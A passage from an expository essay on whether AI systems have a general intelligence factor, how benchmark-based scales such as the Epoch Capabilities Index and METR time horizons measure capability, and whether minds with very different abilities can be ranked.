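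They left open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning learned expertise. An intelligence test should contain problems that are new to the test-taker, and it is hard to be sure which problems were in a model's training data. Krakauer says they concluded that the factor reflects achievement, but they did not go that far. The question matters for Chollet's and Wang's definitions, which distinguish skill from the ability to acquire it. Measures of skill could share a strong general factor across models even if measures of how fast the models learn did not.

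### Three factors, or one and a bit

A year earlier, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). Together, these explained 82 per cent of the variance. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, a pattern that a single ability would not produce.

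But 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and nine of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.22 to 0.51, so a researcher could extract a general factor from them, as researchers did with Thurstone's primary abilities.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation compares the order of the models, not their exact scores. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI cautions that including models released over a long period raises these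 correlations.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* divides the scores into components. The first accounts for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks count positively towards it. The second is on the border of statistical significance. Models that rank high on it do well at *agentic* tasks, in which a model works through many steps on a computer, and badly at understanding images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were from OpenAI. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic made Claude like this on purpose.

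### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that AI had a strong general factor, which then began to break up. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but more than half the scores are missing. Only 19 models have scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Across these 19 models, the first component accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in scores.

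To remove the effect of progress over time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All the correlations remained positive, and the first component still explained 77 per cent of the variance. So the general factor is not just a result of later models being better. The adjustment doesn't remove the effect of model size, because a company may release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

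The evidence for a break-up comes from dividing the models by period, using four of the five benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models added a second dimension to the scores, which separates skill at hard problems from broad recall.

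The figure of 64 per cent is weak evidence. Krakauer checked the other results by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models, which removes any real correlation. With seven models, the shuffled scores produced a first component of 64 per cent or more one time in twenty. With four models this would happen far more often, since random scores for four models on four tests give a first component of about 60 per cent on average. No second component passed the shuffling test in any period where Krakauer could apply it. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first component always accounted for at least 90 per cent of the variance in the four benchmarks.

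The drop from 92 to 77 per cent on all five benchmarks between the first two periods in the table is better evidence. Krakauer attributes it to companies beginning to specialise. But each figure comes from seven models, and the shuffling tests compare each figure with chance, not the two figures with each other. The second period was also shorter, so its models may have differed less in overall ability, which tends to lower correlations.

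Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most of the remaining correlations are negative, and takes this as a sign that AI systems trade one ability for another. But the negative correlations are mostly a result of arithmetic. All five benchmarks count about equally towards the general factor, so removing it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. Those differences must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. It is more informative that some pairs are still positively correlated, namely competition mathematics with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

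### Why the results differ

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in ten popular benchmarks, and interpreted this partly as a sign that the benchmarks overlap. *AGC-Bench* (2026) found an even stronger factor in tests of creativity, and this factor hardly weakened when the analysis controlled for reasoning ability. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that one factor accounted for much less of the variance when they gave models written versions of 13 laboratory psychology tasks, such as repeating digits backwards and working out what a character in a story believes.

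| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | One factor, 81.5% |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 | First component 39%, weak second |

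The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first component's share of the variance depends partly on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 60 per cent of the variance with five tests but only about 51 per cent with forty. This effect is too small to account for the differences between the percentages.

The ADeLe Team, which developed the evaluation method of that name, offers two explanations. One is that the set of models keeps changing. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that nearly all models have, as nearly all people have language, or one that nearly all lack. In 2019 hardly any model could solve competition math problems. Once some could and others couldn't, mathematical ability could show up as a factor, and that factor will disappear if every model can solve them.

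The other explanation is that researchers use narrow sets of tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of next-word prediction and found a factor for it. Ilić and Gignac included none, so they could not have found that factor. Psychologists spent decades assembling a varied set of tests for people, but nobody has done the same for AI systems.

The ADeLe Team adds that it is inconsistent to call models "jagged", meaning surprisingly good at some things and bad at others, while claiming they have only one to three underlying abilities. This argument is less convincing, because when a first component explains half the variance, the other half can still reflect jaggedness.

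### Ability profiles instead of factors

The ADeLe method defines the abilities in advance instead of extracting them from scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers write a scale for each of 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Level 0 means no demand, and the top level is 5 or more.
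2. A language model, GPT-4o, uses these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
3. The system under test answers the questions. For each demand, the researchers plot its success rate at each level, leaving out questions that make a higher demand of some other kind.
4. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62 per cent of the questions on that plot right. If the researchers included the hardest questions 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40, but the ability would stay at 4.3. The ability would also stay the same if every other model were removed, whereas a factor score depends on which models are in the sample.

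The profiles also help to predict failures. Suppose a system's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2. In tests on 15 models, predictions based on the demands were better than those of rival methods on unfamiliar tasks.

Researchers still chose the 18 demands and wrote the levels. Five people who rated a sample of questions mostly agreed with one another and with GPT-4o, which shows that the scales are clear, but not that they are the only reasonable ones. The ADeLe Team doesn't consider the initial list of abilities very important, as long as the resulting profiles predict performance. The method also doesn't produce a total score, so ranking two models with different strengths still requires deciding how much each ability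 counts.

Zhou and colleagues' approach is most useful for finding out what a benchmark measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks were supposed to test with the demands their questions made. The best match was 40 per cent, and nine benchmarks scored zero. Researchers may therefore be mistaken when they call a factor "reasoning" because several benchmarks with that label load on it. Hou and colleagues found a similar problem with labels from psychology. Sorting their 13 tasks into traditional groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, gave no reliable advantage in predicting scores, and about one in seven random groupings did at least as well.

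### What a general score can predict

A few dimensions summarize scores on existing benchmarks very efficiently. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) examined a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks and found that two dimensions were enough to fill in missing scores about as well as possible. The first ranks models by general capability. The second describes which subjects a model is relatively stronger in, rather than how good it is overall.

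Scores on new benchmarks are harder to predict than scores on familiar ones. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), two general factors explained only 22 per cent of the differences between systems on new benchmarks. Factors from Epoch AI's fuller table raised this to 39 per cent. Better data would probably raise it further, but both figures are far below the 90 per cent that a first component can explain on a few familiar tests.

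A general score is also much better at separating strong models from weak ones than at ordering the strongest. Hardy and colleagues estimated a general factor from six benchmarks, adjusting for variables such as who submitted each model, and compared the resulting ranking with the leaderboard's. The two rankings correlated at 0.86, and about 90 per cent of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in its top 1 per cent, only one stayed there. People who argue about which AI system is the most intelligent are usually comparing models from this group.

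### One ability or many?

A strong first component could arise in two ways, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, improving a single underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In the contingent case, models have many separate abilities, and developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Similarly, pupils at a rich school may do better in both French and chemistry because the school has better teachers in both, even if learning French doesn't help with chemistry. The two cases produce nearly the same benchmark scores, just as Spearman's and Thomson's theories imply the same correlations between people's test scores.

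The history of AI includes examples of both. AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models overtook specialised programs at many language tasks after learning only to predict text. Epoch AI takes Claude's profile of scores as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Hardy and colleagues found similar evidence. Some of the training that made models better at following instructions was associated with lower scores on a test of flexible reasoning, after allowing for general ability.

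Model size is the most obvious candidate for a common cause. Hou and colleagues found that their first component correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. When they removed the effect of size, the component's share fell from 39 to 27 per cent. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often little more than a stand-in for size. That factor disappeared in a statistical model that treated size and abilities separately.

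This doesn't rule out a general ability. Larger networks may do better at everything because size improves some basic capacity, such as finding patterns in text. In that case, removing the effect of size would also remove the effect of that capacity. But larger networks may instead have room for more unrelated skills. Epoch AI suggests checking whether general capability predicts scores on a benchmark that measures something unusual. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what would be unusual for it.

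### Putting people on the same scale

None of these general factors is based on human scores. People tend to do well on abstract puzzles such as the ARC tests and score close to chance on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale that included people couldn't represent both results, because it would have to place a model both above and below the same person.

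In 2026 researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to four axes and added nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. They named each axis after the benchmarks that define it. By the end of August 2026 the results were:

| Axis | Leading AI models compared with people |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
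| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer) | About level with skilled non-specialists |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because nobody had tested the leading models |

On the hardest set of GPQA questions, skilled non-specialists scored 22 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Subject experts scored 81 per cent and the best model 95 per cent.

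The evidence that one axis is too few is stronger than the evidence that four is the right number. The four axes predicted held-out scores much better than one did, but the data alone didn't determine them. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the analysis gave different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as non-specialists on every axis and that a new model is probably better than its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the leading models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

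Abilities also correlate differently in people and in models. In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the different colour that the word spells. Hou and colleagues found that scores on a written version correlated with memory for digits at 0.44 across models, whereas the two correlate at only 0.06 in people. The same test may also measure different abilities in people and models. Models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for people, but reversed lists of three digits correctly only 61 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for people. The digits stayed in the model's input throughout, so a task that tests memory in people mostly tested whether the model could copy and reverse text.

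## Can we say how much more intelligent one system is than another?

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't show how far apart they were, and many claims about AI are about the size of the gaps. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it if it sees, or expects to see, AI's contribution to research double the pace at which capabilities improve. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

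"Twice as fast" requires an interval scale, on which differences have a size, because speed is distance divided by time. In his August essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI has no such scale. He thinks tests for people have the same problem.

### Why IQ points are equal steps

A classic IQ score is a person's rank in the population, converted to a bell curve. Someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people gets 115, and someone who scores higher than 97.7 per cent gets 130. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because psychologists chose a bell curve, although the first step takes a person past 34 per cent of the population and the second past only 2 per cent.

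Other scales would fit the same ranks. Suppose that every 15 IQ points multiplied a person's underlying ability by 1.5. If ability at an IQ of 100 is 1, it is 1.5 at 115, 2.25 at 130 and about 3.4 at 145. The step from 130 to 145 is then more than twice as large as the step from 100 to 115, although everyone's IQ is unchanged. Psychologists can still average IQs and correlate them with other things. As Lewis explains, these methods still work when the scale is stretched a good deal, and most of the conclusions are only about who does better.

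### Are abilities quantities at all?

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection since the 1990s. He argues that whether an ability is quantitative is an empirical question, and that psychologists have assumed the answer instead of testing it. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, which anyone can check by laying two one-metre rods end to end beside a two-metre rod. There is no similar way to add the abilities of two mediocre mathematicians and get the ability of a good one. An attribute can also have an order without having comparable differences, as with ranks in an army. In his 2008 paper *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell concluded that it is. He partly blames Stevens, who defined measurement as assigning numbers according to a rule, a definition so broad that it covers almost any way of scoring a test.

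One reply uses a model that the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. In it, the odds that a person answers a question correctly depend only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7. If Ann has odds of 1 to 1 on an easy question and 1 to 9 on a hard one, Ben, who is one unit better, has odds of 2.7 to 1 and 2.7 to 9, so his lead over her is the same size on both. Chess ratings work the same way. A player with 100 more Elo points than an opponent should score about 64 per cent, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters.

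Rasch's model partly answers Michell, because real answers could fail to fit it. But many tests don't fit, because some questions separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others, and testers who want to use the model have to leave out the questions that don't fit. Michell also noticed that the model's equal units depend on people answering inconsistently. If each question had a precise cutoff, so that everyone above a certain ability got it right and everyone below got it wrong, someone who passed ten questions would be ahead of someone who passed nine, but by an unknown amount. Lewis suggests that a question with a blurry cutoff can carry more information than one with a sharp cutoff, though only if the blur reflects ability and not random noise.

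A better reply came in 1964, when Duncan Luce and John Tukey published the theory of *conjoint measurement*. Two attributes can turn out to be quantities even if nobody can add up either of them directly, as long as they jointly affect something that people can put in order. Here, ability and difficulty jointly affect success. Suppose that

- Bea does exactly as well on a hard question as Ann does on a medium one, and
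- Cal does exactly as well on the medium question as Bea does on an easy one.

Bea does as well on the hard question as Ann does on the medium one, so her lead over Ann makes up for the difference between hard and medium. In the same way, Cal's lead over Bea makes up for the difference between medium and easy. If such differences add up, Cal must do exactly as well on the hard question as Ann does on the easy one. This test uses only comparisons of who does better, so it doesn't assume that the differences add up. Michell accepts that this kind of evidence could settle the matter, and complains that psychologists have mostly ignored it.

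Even a perfect result would leave open the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithms of another number, a player's *strength*, which grows by a factor of about 1.78 with every 100 points. Both scales predict exactly the same results, but they give different sizes for the gaps between players. The gap between players rated 1,000 and 1,100 equals the gap between players rated 2,000 and 2,100 when measured in Elo points, but the second gap is more than 300 times as large when measured in strength.

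### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on *item response theory*. This is a family of methods, including Rasch's, that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind the index. They treated each benchmark as one large question:

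expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's *discrimination*, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The formula describes an S-shaped curve called the *logistic*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model two units above scores 88 per cent. If α is 2, a model one unit above scores 88 per cent.

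A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, in this case 1,324 from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the difference between C and D matters, so the predictions stay the same if 10 is added to every capability and difficulty. They also stay the same if all the capabilities and difficulties are doubled and every α is halved. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero and the unit by convention, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the ratio between these numbers is meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius.

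Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues gave their statistical model no release dates, yet its estimates of the leading AI models' capabilities rose in a fairly straight line over time. This supports the claim only weakly, because nobody knows whether progress was really steady. The scale also made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that their data on early models were too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later step feel smaller.

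### Changing the curve

The size of a step on the index depends partly on the choice of the logistic curve. Suppose three models score 27, 50 and 88 per cent on a benchmark. The table takes the step in capability from 27 to 50 per cent as 1 and gives the size of the step from 50 to 88 per cent:

| Curve | Step from 50% to 88% |
|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.0 |
| Bell curve (cumulative) | 1.9 |
| Straight line with flat ends | 1.7 |
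| Complementary log-log | 1.4 |
| Mirror image of complementary log-log | 2.7 |

The *complementary log-log* curve has the formula 1 − e^(−e^x), where x is capability relative to the benchmark. Unlike the logistic, it is asymmetric. It rises slowly from 0 per cent and approaches 100 per cent quickly. On this curve the two steps are 0.79 and 1.12 units, so the upper step is only 1.4 times as large as the lower one. All five curves put the three models in the same order.

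Data can sometimes show which curve is right. Chess organisations replaced the bell curve with the logistic because weak players beat strong ones more often than the bell curve predicted. But the curves are easiest to tell apart near 0 and 100 per cent, where AI benchmark scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with flat ends fitted about as well as the logistic. METR (2026) compared curves on its own tasks and found that a Weibull curve, which has the same shape as the mirror image in the table, predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic.

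With dozens of overlapping benchmarks, the choice of curve matters less, and Lewis accepts that the index's broad trend would remain under a different curve. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. If we double every gap above 140 on the index and stretch each benchmark's curve to match, the new scale predicts exactly the same scores, but progress above 140 looks twice as fast. Only the rule that every curve must be logistic excludes the stretched scale. Psychologists who drop such rules use a method called Mokken scaling, which gives only a ranking.

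Epoch AI could fairly answer that one simple curve for all benchmarks is better than dozens of odd ones, but this isn't a strong argument, because the logistic doesn't fit much better than its rivals.

The benchmarks also keep changing. The index has risen faster since about mid-2024, when reasoning models began to appear. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared around the same time, and Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 on distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. If the newer benchmarks favour the newer models' strengths, part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks could be sharper without distorting the index.

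### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* avoids arbitrary units by expressing capability in human working time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR calculates it as follows:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks, mostly in software, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, experts estimate them.
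2. The AI system attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the time horizon.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of about 4 minutes. METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

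A system with twice the horizon of another isn't necessarily twice as capable, even though time has a true zero and two hours is twice as long as one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

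He admits that this may be unfair. At an 80 per cent success rate, the gain was only 40 per cent as large as all earlier gains combined. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But any steady exponential has the same consequence. If a quantity doubles every six months, it always gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before. "Twice as fast" also becomes trivial, because a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months gains twice as many minutes in each such period as in the one before, even if the trend never changes.

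Counting doublings gives more plausible results. Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is 6.2 doublings ahead of GPT-4, so the update was about a fifth as large as all the progress between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5. Lewis uses logarithms because the time people need seems to grow exponentially with difficulty. He can recall an answer from the times tables almost at once, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. Few people would call the exam question a million times harder. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon gives results similar to the index's, and Epoch AI estimated when it launched the index that a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling. However, a logarithmic scale has no lowest point, so using one means giving up the true zero.

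Doublings aren't equal steps for AI systems either. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

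Individual horizons also depend on details of the analysis. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When it edited the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 9. Better results lowered the horizon because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted logistic curve steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. Growth rates are more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent.

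### From the score to the ability

METR warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can work alone for 8 hours, or do any job a person does in a day. The human times come from people who are new to the task, and an employee who knew the project would often be faster. Unlike most work, the tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The latest update includes some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

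Lewis generalizes these cautions. We have to infer what a test measures from the score, and then infer the ability we care about from that. If both inferences are moderately reliable, a higher score is still evidence of more ability, but we can say how much more only if they are almost exact. For example, we can measure footballers' running speed on a ratio scale, and faster players are better on the whole, but we can't infer how much better a player is from how much faster he runs. Zinedine Zidane didn't run ten times as fast as an average professional. Rasch's model, which Lewis calls "the right ruler for the wrong thing", doesn't solve this problem, because it measures only how well someone answers the questions.

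Evidence from actual work suggests that the second step is large for AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the 80 per cent horizons people extrapolate from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and that none of the models, including the two that lead the index, met its standard for employees.

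Still, we can compare some gaps without an interval scale. If o3 ranks between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 contains the gap from o3 to GPT-5, so it is larger on every scale that keeps the order. The choice of scale matters when neither gap contains the other, as with GPT-3 to GPT-4 and GPT-4 to GPT-5. It therefore also matters for whether a superintelligence would be further above us than we are above mice. Lewis thinks that people can often judge even these cases roughly. Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and hardly anyone doubts that the second gap is larger. But such judgements fail for gaps of similar size, and they don't provide multiples such as "twice as intelligent".

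### How temperature got its scale

People could once only rank temperatures, too. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), which Lewis cites as a reason for some hope. People first judged heat by touch. In the seventeenth century they built thermoscopes, tubes in which air or liquid expands as it gets hotter. These ranked temperatures more reliably but had no units. Instrument makers later marked two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling of water, and divided the distance between them into equal degrees.

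Thermometers filled with different liquids give different readings between the fixed points. When a mercury thermometer shows 50 degrees, one filled with alcohol shows about 44 and one filled with water about 26. To find out which liquid expands evenly, an investigator would already need to know the true temperature.

Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circle in the eighteenth century by mixing hot and cold water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, and mercury thermometers came closest to reading 50. But he assumed that water needs as much heat to go from 0 to 50 as from 50 to 100. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass did not, while air thermometers did, even when the air inside them had different densities. Chang calls this kind of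 progress *epistemic iteration*, in which investigators use an imperfect standard to build a better one, then correct the original against it.

A temperature scale with a true zero required a theory. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, based his scale on Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine, whose efficiency depends only on the two temperatures it works between, whatever substance it contains. In 1854 he defined the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in at one to the heat it gives out at the other. If it takes in 400 joules from a boiler and gives out 300 to cold water, the boiler is one and a third times as hot as the water. Experiments on real gases then showed that air thermometers already closely matched this scale.

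Even then, Kelvin had a choice of scales. In 1848 he had proposed one on which each degree of temperature difference yields the same work from the same amount of heat. That scale is in effect the logarithm of his later one, and has no lowest point. The later scale was more convenient because it agreed with air thermometers. Choosing between time horizons and their logarithms is a similar decision, but Kelvin had a law of nature that connected both scales to heat and work.

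A theory of intelligence would have to supply a law like that, one that holds for any test, as Carnot's result holds for any substance. Independent measures would also have to agree on the size of the gaps between systems. ECI scores predict the logarithm of the time horizon fairly well, accounting for 85 per cent of its variance in Ho and colleagues' data. But both measures rely heavily on coding and reasoning, so they could share the same distortions. The Legg-Hutter score already has a zero and differences of definite size, but those differences change with the reference machine, much as thermometer readings between the fixed points changed with the liquid.

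Lewis mentions *effective compute* as a possible counterpart to Carnot's engine. It is the amount of computing that an earlier method would need to match a model's performance, so it has a true zero and meaningful multiples. Researchers have also found laws that relate training compute to a model's errors in predicting text. But no known law relates those errors to how well a system can design a drug or run a company, and a model with ten times the effective compute of another isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

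## Can minds with very different abilities be ranked?

Two minds can be some distance apart in intelligence only if they can be ranked, and some pairs may not be rankable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think people and AI systems can't be ranked against each other. They argue against the *linear model*, which places every intelligent being, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent.

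In the usual version of this model, narrow AI such as Deep Blue ranks below people, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is about level with them, and superintelligence is far above. Deep Blue counts as less intelligent than the people it beats at chess because they can do many other things. Forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence also assume a line, since a graph of that growth needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

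### What is "human level"?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human-level intelligence a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people keep revising it, as they did with chess, which was considered a pinnacle of human intellect until machines mastered it. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. It is arguably unprincipled because it judges all minds by what one species does well. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell, and humans have a very limited working memory, read slowly and soon forget what they have learned.

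The complaint that the human standard shifts is the weakest. Many people expected a machine to need broad intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue showed that it didn't, which was a good reason to change the test. Vagueness is a more serious problem, but it only affects close cases. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, yet some men are plainly balder than others. The complaint that the standard is unprincipled matters if we want an objective quantity, but an employer deciding whether a machine could do a person's job has good reason to use a human standard.

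Their main argument doesn't depend on the human standard. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But there is no definitive list of goals and environments or set of weights for them. Someone who lists vision as one ability will get a different average from someone who divides it into twenty, even if both use the same test results. Legg and Hutter's formula supplies weights, but these depend on the choice of reference machine.

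Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that a single scale loses a huge amount of information "to the extent correlations among different dimensions are weak". How much the choice of weights matters therefore depends partly on how strongly the dimensions are correlated, which is a question of fact.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the line with a distinction between *familiar* and *strange* intelligence. A mind is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours, which doesn't make it better. It is outwardly familiar if it behaves as we do, and inwardly familiar if it also works in the same way. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is the strangest we have met. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023) gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go by four games to one. It won with moves that experts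 found bizarre, and in the game it lost, it made mistakes that experts know to avoid.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has a similar category, the *savant system*, which is superhuman at some things and far below human level at others. She includes today's chatbots in it. She also argues that AI could become superintelligent without ever resembling a normal human, so people who expect a humanlike machine first might be surprised.

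Someone who believes in the linear model could accept all of this and compare intelligence to a mountain. Climbers can take different routes, but everyone who reaches the top must pass three-quarters of its height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the comparison because they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarters mark. Schneider's warning is worth heeding whether or not they are right.

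### What one odd mistake shows

Researchers can make an image-labeling program badly mislabel a photograph by altering it so slightly that people see no difference. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that such programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, although some critics had concluded from the errors that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that humans lack general intelligence.

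If a person mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle, we would reasonably suspect a wider problem with their mind, because we know which human abilities go together. We can't assume that the same ones go together in a machine, so we can infer little about its other abilities from one bizarre failure or one impressive success, such as a high score on an IQ test.

This is good advice, especially because testers search for failures. If a program mislabels one image in a thousand, a tester who tries 5,000 will find about five errors, and a reader who sees only those five can't tell how rare they are. But a single mistake can be informative if it has a general cause. A model that miscounts the chairs in one picture because it doesn't register where objects are will probably fail at many other tasks.

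### Generality relative to a set of tasks

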